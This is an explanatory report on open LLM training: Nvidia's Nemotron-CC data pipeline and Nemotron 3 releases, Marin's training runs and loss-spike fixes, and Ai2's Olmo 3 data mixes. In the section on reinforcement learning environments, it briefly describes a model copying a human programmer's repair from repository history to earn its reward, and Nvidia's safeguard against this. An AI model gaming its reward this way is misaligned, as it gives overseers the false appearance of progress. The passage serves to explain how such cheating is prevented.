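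Nvidia used several classifiers because they pick out different pages. In one snapshot, only 10 percent of the pages rated highly by either the DCLM classifier or the FineWeb-Edu classifier were rated highly by both. Nvidia's three classifiers together marked 25 percent of the text as high quality, compared with 9 to 14 percent for any one alone.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a page is useful for training, so Nvidia tested each of the 20 score groups. For each test, it took an 8B model that was 70 percent of the way through its training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34 percent of them from the group being tested. It then used the test results to sort the groups into five quality levels.

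Finally, a 12B model rewrote some of the text, turning low-quality pages into Wikipedia-style passages and high-quality pages into summaries, lists, and questions with answers. Rewriting the high-quality pages was meant to produce more training text, since repeating the same text more than about four times brings little benefit. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised a model's average score from 52.5 to 54.0, but its MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced errors, but they did not check the rewritten text against the originals.

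### Comparing whole datasets

Developers choose between datasets by running ablations, in which they train the same model repeatedly and change only the data. Nvidia trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens for each dataset below. The dataset under test supplied 73 percent of the tokens, and a fixed mix of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia supplied the other 27 percent.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Distinct original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
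|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Models trained on the full Nemotron-CC did about as well as those trained on DCLM. Nemotron-CC has four times as much distinct text, which matters for a long run because a model trained on DCLM would see the same pages many times. Models trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than those trained on DCLM. But that part contains many machine-written questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice, so some of the gain may come from practice with the exam's format. Nvidia also did not remove test questions from the dataset, and they were not removed from DCLM or FineWeb-Edu either.

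A longer training run adds to this suspicion. Nvidia trained an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Nvidia's model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Meta's scored 65.3, but their averages on the other nine tests were almost identical. Even so, the result means a model trained largely on public web text can match a well-known open-weight model of the same size.

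These experiments would be expensive for a newcomer to repeat. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so training an 8B model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. At 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 33,000 hours on one H100, or $67,000 at $2 an hour. Su and colleagues report about 18 such runs, which would cost around $1.2 million. Anyone can now download the dataset, sorted by quality level, along with the classifiers and a version of the processing code.

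Outsiders have used Nvidia's published training data. Nemotron-CC made up most of the pretraining mix for Marin's 32B model, and *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another developer's model, cites Nvidia's pretraining and post-training datasets.

### The Nemotron 3 models

Nvidia also trains its own models on this data. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) introduces a family of three models and promises to release the weights, software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", but its conclusion promises only "most of the training data".

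The smallest model, Nano, has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia released both the base and post-trained versions in December 2025, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#17)*, judged that the company had released the vast majority of its data. Nvidia had promised more than 10 trillion tokens of data for the whole family. This is less than half of what Nano trained on, but developers often repeat good text during training, so the difference doesn't measure how much data is missing.

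Nvidia later released the middle model, Super, with its own report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It also put Super's mix of reinforcement learning tasks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The largest Nemotron 3 model, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. This took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists what was released: the base model, the finished model, a compressed version, the model that graded its conversations, the recipes, the data and the reinforcement learning environments. The new data includes 173 billion tokens of recent computer code and a collection of legal text.

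Nvidia gives the proportions of 19 categories of pretraining text. Web pages, original or rewritten, made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, when Nvidia switched to higher-quality text. It tested new data on the much smaller Nano. For example, adding the legal collection during an extra 100 billion tokens of training raised Nano's average on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

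*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes two occasions when the loss rose and did not recover. The first came after about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, the engineers had begun adding up some gradients in 16-bit numbers, which lost the small contributions from extra layers that predict further ahead. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to 32 bits. The second came at around 16 trillion tokens, and the engineers never found the cause. They avoided it by going back to 15 trillion and lowering the learning rate early, and decided to end the run at 20 trillion. Because the cause is unknown, readers who learn this workaround still can't tell whether their own run will need it.

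Some of the data is probably missing from the release. Nvidia's sources for science questions included an internal proprietary dataset. It also worked with data vendors on research questions that require 50 to 100 web searches, and used office tasks from the vendor AfterQuery. Nvidia's public collection of post-training data may contain some of this material, but someone repeating the recipe will probably need substitutes for the rest.

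Nvidia has since published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), along with two versions of Ultra trained for the International Mathematical Olympiad and their training examples, practice problems and code.

### Environments and teacher models

A reinforcement learning environment gives a model a task and the tools to attempt it, then scores the result. Nvidia publishes a collection of these environments called NeMo Gym and a training system called NeMo RL. It trained Ultra in environments for mathematics, coding, web search, office work, customer service and other tasks.

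The software engineering environment is a good example of the work involved. The model receives a real code repository with a known fault and can take up to 200 turns to repair it. It earns a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. A repository normally contains its later history, so a model could find the human programmer's repair and copy it. Nvidia deleted that history and blocked commands that could fetch it from the internet. A newcomer who overlooked this step might train a model to cheat and mistake the rising reward for progress.

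With so many environments, each training batch contains only a few examples of any one skill. Nvidia therefore trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into Ultra, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Ultra, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject scores every token of it:

A = ln(p_teacher) − ln(p_student)

p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities the two models give to the token the student wrote. If the teacher gives it 0.6 and the student 0.3, A is ln 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.4, A is about −3.0, and training makes it much less likely. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, gives all the tokens in a long answer the same score, while a teacher scores each token and so can show where the answer went wrong.

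Nvidia did this in two rounds. It distilled the first group of teachers into Ultra, used the improved Ultra as the starting point for more teachers, and then distilled the old and new teachers together.

| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Office work (GDPVal) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
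| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Ultra learned very little from its expert-question teacher, which had trained on new solutions written mostly by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nvidia thinks Ultra rarely produced reasoning like that in those solutions, so the teacher had few chances to reward it. Most of Nvidia's other teachers had also trained on different examples from Ultra's, which caused the same problem. A short warm-up on the teachers' examples helped with practical tasks; without it, the office score reached only 35.3.

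*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also mentions an alternative that did worse on some tests, in which the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, not just the one the student had written.

The method spread quickly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode, credits the Chinese company Xiaomi with introducing it in January 2026. By June, DeepSeek and Nvidia had both used it with more than ten teachers. But the host, Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo 3 with Timbers, said Olmo's post-training had already strained Ai2's capacity to organize the work. A large company can give each teacher to a separate team. Lambert also said he could not usefully advise other post-training projects without spending about 20 hours a week on the details of each. Both remarks suggest that teams still need experienced staff to use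 a published recipe.

### What most frontier projects keep private

Most frontier developers publish far less data than Nvidia does. The evidence on how much the missing data matters is uneven.

A developer that pays to license books or news archives usually cannot redistribute them. Even Nvidia's dataset experiments used books and papers that are not part of Nemotron-CC. These stayed the same in every run, so the experiments do not show how much they contributed.

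A company with a popular chatbot can see what people ask for and where the answers fail. Nvidia instead started from public collections of conversations and had a language model write the user's later messages. It did not compare training on this data with training on a large company's private records, so we can only guess how much those records help.

Ultra's office score rose 17.8 points after training that relied on expert-written tasks from AfterQuery. This is better evidence, but the training also used answers from a stronger model, and Nvidia did not test whether free tasks would have worked as well.

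**Reinforcement learning environments.** Ultra's first stage of reinforcement learning raised its scores from 55.7 to 82.7 on customer service tasks and from 14.3 to 31.0 on web research. DeepSeek also credited generated tasks and environments for much of V4.1-Flash's improvement. An outsider also has to keep the environments running, and Nvidia attributed 36 percent of its software failures in this stage to the tools and isolated test computers that the model used.

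Developers mostly publish the mixture they chose and leave out the ones that failed. Each experiment of the size Nvidia used costs about $67,000, so a list of 50 failed mixtures could save another team more than $3 million if the results carried over to its own model. Su and colleagues had the time and resources to try only one way of combining their classifiers, so even a published method may not be the best available.

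A newcomer can generate substitutes for some of this material with open-weight models. Nvidia used models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Alibaba and others to write training examples on a large scale. This saves money but makes it harder to tell how much of a model's ability comes from its maker's own recipe.

### Relying on a company that sells chips

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and invests in companies that buy them (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Free data and software help more companies train models, and most of those companies will need chips. Nvidia therefore has less reason to keep its training recipes secret than a company whose main product is a model.

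The same interest affects what Nvidia publishes. Ultra's recipe uses Nvidia's own 4-bit number format for much of the arithmetic, and the infrastructure advice is largely about Nvidia's racks. Someone with other chips would have to change these parts. The training text isn't tied to Nvidia's hardware, and Marin trained on it with Google's chips.

A change of leadership could also change how much Nvidia publishes. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The board reinstated him on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). While he was gone, some investors worried that Nvidia would support the wider AI industry less without him. His absence was too short to test whether Nvidia would have published less.

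If Nvidia stopped releasing data, existing copies would remain usable but slowly go out of date. The code collection released with Ultra, for example, ends in September 2025. Other groups could process newer web pages with Nvidia's public software, but they would have to pay for the computing and any new experiments.

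## Marin: a training run carried out in public

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab", meaning that it shares the whole process of making a model as well as the result. Researchers describe each experiment in a public GitHub issue before they run it. The code, data recipes and loss curves are also public, and outsiders can argue about a run on the project's Discord server while it is going. Anyone could watch Marin's 32B model train on its initial pretraining mix, about 97 percent of which came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC.

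The public record includes unsuccessful experiments. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists three attempts to improve the last stage of training with reformatted text from Wikipedia, research papers and Stack Exchange, none of which helped much. Marin also found that a published method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones was not worth using in place of the project's own rules of thumb.

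### The 8B model and z-loss

Marin first set out to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. Its retrospective on that run divides 12.75 trillion tokens of training into five phases, none of them planned in advance. The team changed the data when it began to run out of text and enlarged the batch when Google lent it a different set of chips. It got the idea of testing a running average of the model's weights from DeepSeek's V3 report, but at first got the average backwards. For the first 2.7 trillion tokens, it also used Llama 2's settings for tracking word order instead of Llama 3's. According to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the model still matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

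The Marin team briefly trained a mostly trained model further on a mix in which 30 percent of the text came from a high-quality source. Surprisingly, the model got better at predicting similar text but no better at the tests. The team thinks this is because encyclopedias and papers contain few multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, which are common on the ordinary web. Test scores improved when half of the 30 percent came from FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers, but using FLAN for the whole 30 percent was worse than changing nothing.

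The 8B run also had a fault that took several attempts to find. As the team lowered the learning rate towards the end of a side experiment, the training loss crept up. Resetting the optimizer did not help, and neither did removing weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The team then repeated the run while measuring the size of the parameters in each part of the model, and saw that those in the output layer were growing out of control.

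The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ)/Z, where zᵢ is its logit and Z is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to keep logits small. Z-loss adds a penalty that does:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token) + 0.0001 × (ln Z)²

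When ln Z is 10, the penalty is a negligible 0.01, but when ln Z is 100, the penalty is 1, a large part of the total loss. Adding this penalty, called z-loss, fixed the problem. The Marin team had known about z-loss from the start but left it out to keep things simple.

### Loss spikes in the 32B run

For the 32B model, Marin copied the dimensions of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier open model from Ai2, and otherwise scaled up its own 8B recipe. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the settings. The phases below come from Marin's retrospective on the run.

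| Steps | Tokens | What the team did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80,000 | 2.68 trillion | Llama-style model | Worsening loss spikes |
| From 80,000 | about 0.02 trillion | Rebuilt optimizer state, tried Muon | Discarded |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.68 trillion | Added QK-Norm | No more spikes |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 trillion | First cooldown | Discarded |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 trillion | Second cooldown | Final model |

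The spikes were more frequent than in the 8B run, but at first the loss always came back down. When Liang posted the curve online, some people told the team that the run was doomed and others that it looked fine. The team was inclined to believe the second group because trial runs at 22B and 70B had been smooth, and the new model was well ahead of the 8B model for the same amount of computing.

The team still tried to prevent the spikes, starting with the standard remedy of gradient clipping. If g is the full list of gradients and ‖g‖ its length (the square root of the sum of the squares), clipping replaces g with

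g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

where c is the cap. Marin's cap was 1.0, but the usual length was about 0.2, so a gradient four times the normal size passed through untouched. After 56,400 steps the team lowered the cap to 0.2, which would cut such a gradient to a quarter. The spikes continued.

Adam rescales the gradients before it changes the parameters, so a small gradient can still produce a large change. At about 72,200 steps, the team began to limit the size of these changes. The software tracked the average and standard deviation of the last 128 updates and scaled down any update more than two standard deviations above the average. Marin also used a rule, modelled on OLMo's code, that skipped such updates entirely. Luca Soldaini, an Ai2 researcher who worked on OLMo, had suggested it. These measures may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the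 update limit for a few thousand steps just before the worst trouble.

Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not fully recover. The team first rebuilt the optimizer's records from the last good checkpoint so that the update limit would be based on sound history. The fix worked for a few thousand steps.

Next it replaced Adam with Muon. Adam sets the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole table of weights together. It takes a running average of the table's gradients, M, and factors it as

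M = U S Vᵀ

The gradient matrix can be factored as U S Vᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains the strength of the gradient along each one. Muon discards S and uses U Vᵀ as the update, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest. The Muon run looked good for a while, but then its loss climbed too. This was a weak test of Muon because Marin had kept a learning rate schedule designed for Adam. The project's later models use a version of Muon.

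### How QK-Norm and QK-Clip work

What finally worked was a change to attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query, q, and a key, k, each a list of d numbers. It scores earlier token j for current token i as

s = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

and gives each earlier token a share of attention proportional to exp(s). If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first gets about 2.7 times as much attention. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold, the scores become 200 and 100, and the second token gets practically nothing. A small change in the weights can then move all the attention from one token to another, and the loss may jump.

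QK-Norm rescales each query before the layer computes the scores, and does the same to each key:

q′ = q / √((q₁² + … + q_d²)/d)

Every query and key now has length √d, so no attention score can exceed √d, which is about 11.3 for Marin's 128-number queries. The model can still learn a multiplier that raises this limit, but scores no longer rise just because the weights that produce the queries and keys have grown.

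Marin kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or some 300 steps, though Marin's first write-up gives 6.5 billion tokens. The rest of the run had no spikes. The model already had z-loss, but that acts on the output scores, not on attention.

Moonshot AI had the same kind of problem with Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that it trained with Muon. In a smaller test, attention scores had passed 1,000. K2 stores its keys in a compressed form and does not rebuild them in full when it generates text, which rules out QK-Norm. Moonshot's 2025 report on the model introduces QK-Clip instead, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys whenever the scores get too large. Attention runs several times in parallel in each layer, and each of these parallel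 parts is called a head. After every training step, the software finds the highest score, S_max, in each head. If it is above 100, the basic rule multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by

√(100/S_max)

For a head that reached 400, the factor is √0.25, or 0.5. Halving both sets of weights cuts the score from 400 to 100. Heads below the limit stay as they are. K2's compressed attention needs a slight variation, because all the heads share part of each key and the software must leave that part unchanged. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens this way without a loss spike.

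### Two faults in the cooldown

Marin finished the 32B run with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls and better data makes up part of the mix. After the first cooldown, the model did well on most tests but scored 54.7 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

Leaked test questions caused the low GSM8K score, although leaks normally raise scores. A mathematics collection that Marin had downloaded included a file of GSM8K test problems. The team had already changed its software to drop the file, but the cluster was still using a copy saved before the change. The leaked problems lacked the calculator notes that appear in the standard test prompt, such as "16-7=9" inside double angle brackets. After training on them, the model gave the standard wording a very low probability, which seems to have made its answers worse. It did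 much better when the team left the notes out of the prompt. If the leak had raised the score, the team might have been slower to look for it.

Close to the end, at about step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. This pointed to the data, since a damaged model would have done worse on both. Marin's software put documents in random order using the formula

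p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of documents and a shares no factor with N. If N is 10, a is 3 and b is 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. Every document comes up once, and the computer does not need to store a list. But with ten million documents and a step of 3, the software would read the collection from front to back three times over. If the documents are stored source by source, each batch then contains very similar text.

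The team switched to a Feistel permutation, a technique from cryptography. It writes the document's number in binary and splits the digits into a left half L and a right half R. Each round replaces them with

L′ = R and R′ = L ⊕ F(R, key)

F is a scrambling function, and ⊕ flips each digit of L where F gives a 1. Document 6, for example, is 0110 in binary, so L is 01 and R is 10. If F gives 11, both new halves are 10, and document 6 moves to position 10, which is 1010 in binary. Anyone with the key can undo a round, so no two documents can land in the same position. After several rounds, neighbouring documents are far apart.

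Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with the new shuffle and a different mathematics collection. It added Python code partway through.

| Base model | Average of 19 tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, first cooldown | 63.0 | 54.7 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
| Marin 32B, final | 65.2 | 69.1 | 15.3 | 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 76.4 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
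| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 65.1 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 68.1 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 (Nvidia) | 68.6 | 84.1 | 68.3 | 59.2 |

The second cooldown gained 2.2 points on average, but it changed both the shuffle and the data, so their effects can't be separated. The final model beat OLMo 2, until then the best fully open base model, and matched Gemma. It scored below Qwen 2.5, which was about a year old, and an Nvidia model less than half its size, mostly because it was weaker in mathematics and code.

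### How much one engineer did alone

In a post on the Google Open Source Blog, Marin presents its summer 2025 training run as evidence that small teams can train serious models. One engineer worked on the project full-time, and a few PhD students advised him or her when their dissertations left them time. On Marin's own tests, the resulting model tied with the base version of Olmo 3 32B, which a much larger team released a month later.

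Hall, who was evidently that engineer, described the run less favorably a year later. He wrote that one full-time person was "not enough" to look after a large run on borrowed chips that Google could take back at any moment, and that the model had "somehow limped across the finish line". He had led the development of Levanter, the training software, and had already used it to train the 8B model.

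Hall also had good advice. Besides Soldaini, Marin thanks Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, and Elie Bakouch, who worked on Hugging Face's SmolLM3, for their help with the loss spikes. An engineer without his connections might not have got an answer from any of them. However, the retrospective credits only one measure to a particular adviser, Soldaini's skipped updates, and it didn't solve the problem.

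The free computing was probably harder to replace than the advice. Marin's training would have cost about $2.1 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, assuming the speed Ai2 reached with its own 32B model. That includes $300,000 for the discarded cooldown.

The knowledge in the QK-Norm episode is hard to classify as either public or tacit. The method was published, Ai2 and Google DeepMind had both reported that it helped against spikes, and Qwen's public design included it. Hall and his colleagues knew all this and thought they could do without QK-Norm. Their view was reasonable, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without the method, and Marin still thinks that better settings might have made it unnecessary. The team lacked the judgement to tell which published advice applied to its own run, which is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. It gained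 that judgement through a public failure that the next team can read about, and the discarded restarts used less than half a percent as many tokens as the final model.

### Forecasting a run before it starts

Open Athena, a nonprofit that wants to give universities access to frontier-scale AI, took over Marin's staffing in 2025. The full-time team grew from one person to ten and began replacing guesses with forecasts.

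Marin's Delphi is a set of models trained with the same recipe at increasing amounts of compute, up to 10²³ FLOP. Engineers fit a curve to the losses of the small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. Hall reports that Delphi's curves predicted the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute to within 0.2 percent. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* explains that the project released every checkpoint, the data behind its graphs and the software that rebuilds the training mix, so others can check this result.

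A team that has never trained a model of a given size can compare its run with a forecast. If the loss departs from the forecast, something is probably wrong, even if the curve looks healthy. Argonne had no such forecast for its 80B model.

Marin's first public test of this at scale was a mixture-of-experts model with 129B parameters, 16B of them active, trained on a trillion tokens with about 10²³ FLOP. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training began (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than predicted, by less than 1 percent, and the run had no loss spikes. Hall adds that the new design was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's dense models, but only 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's older chips.

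The forecast covered only loss, and a model can match its forecast loss exactly and still be poor at mathematics, as Marin 32B was.

### The 535B run

In the summer of 2026, the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife Lori gave Marin the use of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. The team planned a model with 535B parameters, 23B of them active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) includes a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text.

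This time the learning rate came from a formula that the team had fitted to small runs. Dial gives it as

learning rate = 0.0876 × T^−0.346 × H^−0.345 × √B

for the parts of the model that use Adam. T is the number of training tokens, H is the model's width and B is the number of tokens per batch. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per batch, this comes to about 0.00076. The rate for the parts that use Muon is 13/3 times as high, or about 0.0033. A formula like this is codified knowledge in its purest form. BigScience had to find out by trial that OpenAI's published learning rate was too high for its own model, and a newcomer who uses Marin's design can now calculate one. With a different design, the newcomer would have to fit the formula again.

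Before the launch, the team also ran the new hardware as much as possible and read the graphs by eye to find problems it had not anticipated. In about one run in ten, an error in a calculation split across chips made the output layer's measured size collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. In another test, the layer that turns tokens into numbers seemed to work normally, but raising its learning rate by just 20 percent produced gradient spikes 60 times the normal size. Leaving out z-loss made the loss blow up in long runs. Marin's new optimizer held the size of the output layer's weights fixed, but a multiplier just before that layer grew instead.

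The data came from 152 open datasets, and a few labs produced most of the text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team sorted the data into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran about 1,000 small experiments to decide how much of each group to use. The results are public, including those for mixtures that did badly. The software also removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question, which should catch leaks like the GSM8K file.

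Pretraining ended on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. By the usual estimate, it took 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²), or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twice the compute used for the 32B run and three quarters of that used for DeepSeek-V3. Two weeks after the launch, Hall described the run as almost boring. Its loss was following the forecast, and the software recovered from hardware failures so reliably that the engineers on call did not need pagers.

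Hall missed most of the preparation because of a holiday and a long illness, but the project hardly slowed down. Another engineer joined only weeks before the launch and still worked on both the data and the low-level training code. So the knowledge was no longer limited to one person, and at least one new colleague could learn it quickly. Yet Hall also writes that the loss curves would not have been nearly as good without Larry Dial, who led the design of the model, and all ten people could ask one another for help.

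Outsiders have been slower to contribute. In October 2026 Marin released Snowball, a 67B model with 2B active parameters. Feuer (2026) notes in *Post-Training in the Open* that this was the first time anyone outside Stanford and Open Athena had contributed substantially, more than two years after the project began. The three outside contributors he names work at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, so they were not beginners. Others may have learned from Marin's logs and used the knowledge elsewhere, but they would not appear on its list of contributors.

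## Olmo 3: a complete release whose main authors then left

By late 2026, Marin no longer depended on one engineer. Ai2, by contrast, lost several of the people who had trained Olmo 3. In November 2025 it published one of the most complete records of how a large language model was trained, but by May 2026 they were at Microsoft. Their departure is a rough test of how useful such a record is without the people who did the work.

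Ai2 released the first Olmo in early 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, which has 7B, 13B and 32B models. Ai2 released these with full training data, code and logs, and thousands of checkpoints. Olmo 3 added reasoning models, and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, followed in December 2025.

### What Ai2 released

For each stage of the base model's training, Ai2 released both the mix it trained on and the larger pool of text it had chosen from.

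| Stage | Dataset | Mix (tokens) | Pool (tokens) | Main contents of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion | 9.31 trillion | Web pages (76 percent), academic PDFs (14), code (7) |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion | 2.19 trillion | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning, good web pages |
| Long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 100 billion for the 32B model | 639 billion | Two thirds midtraining data, one third long PDFs |

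Another collection, Dolci, contains the post-training data. The public software includes a tool for removing leaked test questions. Outsiders can also take a checkpoint from any stage and train it differently from there.

Ettinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the released mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during training, so an outsider who trains on them might get different results.

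Ai2's $2.75 million cost figure for the 32B model does not include Olmo 3.1, for which Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. At the same $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $226,000. The extra training raised the model's AIME scores by at least 5 points and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, by more than 20.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B beat Qwen 3 32B on 7 of the 16 tests in Ai2's comparison. Its average was higher, 75.9 against 75.1, because it scored 68.1 on IFBench and Qwen scored 37.3. Without that test, Qwen's average is higher, 77.6 against 76.5.

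Ai2 also trained Olmo on answers from Qwen 3 32B. In the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, Ettinger and colleagues took the better ones from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from a Qwen model with only 0.6B parameters. They think a model learns mainly from the difference between the two answers. The worked examples came from various other companies' models. Ai2 therefore came close to Qwen's performance partly by training on Qwen's answers, which it could do because Alibaba had released the weights.

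### How Ai2 chose the pretraining mix

An outsider could repeat the method Ai2 used to decide how much text to take from each topic. Ai2 first sorted its web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and graded each page for quality. It then chose the proportions as follows:

1. Train many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens of differently mixed text. Ai2's rule of thumb is five models per category, or 120 for 24 topics.
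2. Measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to a set of test questions, in bits per byte (lower is better).
3. For each test, fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions of the mix.
4. Search for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any topic more than about four to seven times.

The limit on repetition matters because some useful topics are small. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the limit is seven passes, it can supply at most 700 billion of the 6 trillion tokens, or about 12 percent.

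Each tiny model takes 6 × (30 × 10⁶) × (3 × 10⁹), or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual formula. All 120 take about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about two days on one H100 at 400 trillion operations per second. Models this small probably use a chip less efficiently, but a university group could still afford the experiments. One of Nvidia's dataset comparisons cost about $67,000.

Ai2 also repeated the best pages within each topic more often. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, the software drops the worst 40 percent of pages and uses the top 5 percent seven times.

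The academic PDFs were ready much later than the other sources, so the team froze the proportions it had already chosen. It then treated that mix as one ingredient and searched only for the best way to combine it with the PDFs.

The team tested the new web topic proportions on models with 1B parameters. Compared with the topics' natural proportions, the new proportions improved the average result by 0.056 bits per byte. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035 bits per byte.

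The team chose the topic proportions using an older public dataset, DCLM, because its own web pages were not ready, and it assumed the results would carry over. The finished pages are now public, so someone repeating the work could use them instead.

### Where readers have to guess

Ai2 relied more on judgement when it chose the midtraining data. To test a new dataset, the team usually mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a partly finished model on the mix, and compared the result with training on web text alone. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources and ran 80 of these small tests.

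The team then combined the promising datasets into trial mixes of 100 billion tokens. It went through five main rounds of these trials, and Ettinger and colleagues report the results of three. They also tried two deliberately lopsided mixes:

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Science (multiple choice) | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions and answers | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 72.5 |
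| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 73.1 |

The final data mix is a compromise, because more mathematics and code would have raised scores in those subjects by a few points but lowered the score on general questions by about seven. Ettinger and colleagues say they found "a healthy balance".

The Olmo 3 team publishes the exact proportions of its midtraining mix, so an outsider can copy them. For example, 10 percent of the tokens are rewritten Python code and 5.9 percent are multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions. But the team's account of midtraining gives no formula for deriving these percentages from the test results. Outsiders who wanted a stronger mathematics model would know which way to change the mix but would have to guess how far. Some of the missing knowledge is probably what Collins calls relational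 tacit knowledge, which the Olmo 3 team could have written down but didn't.

The same account describes a failure that would puzzle a newcomer. The team tried adding chat examples that contained special tokens marking the start and end of each message. The model began producing these tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the testing software could no longer read the answers. Replacing the special tokens with ordinary text brought the score back to 46. Ai2 removed the special tokens, and anyone who reads the account can avoid the problem.

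### What outsiders have trained

Google's rerun of the 7B model is the closest an outside group has come to repeating the training. After pretraining, Amirkhanyan and colleagues repeated midtraining and matched Ai2's results at that stage. They used the reconstructed data mix and a simpler learning rate schedule than Ai2's, so neither difference seems to matter much.

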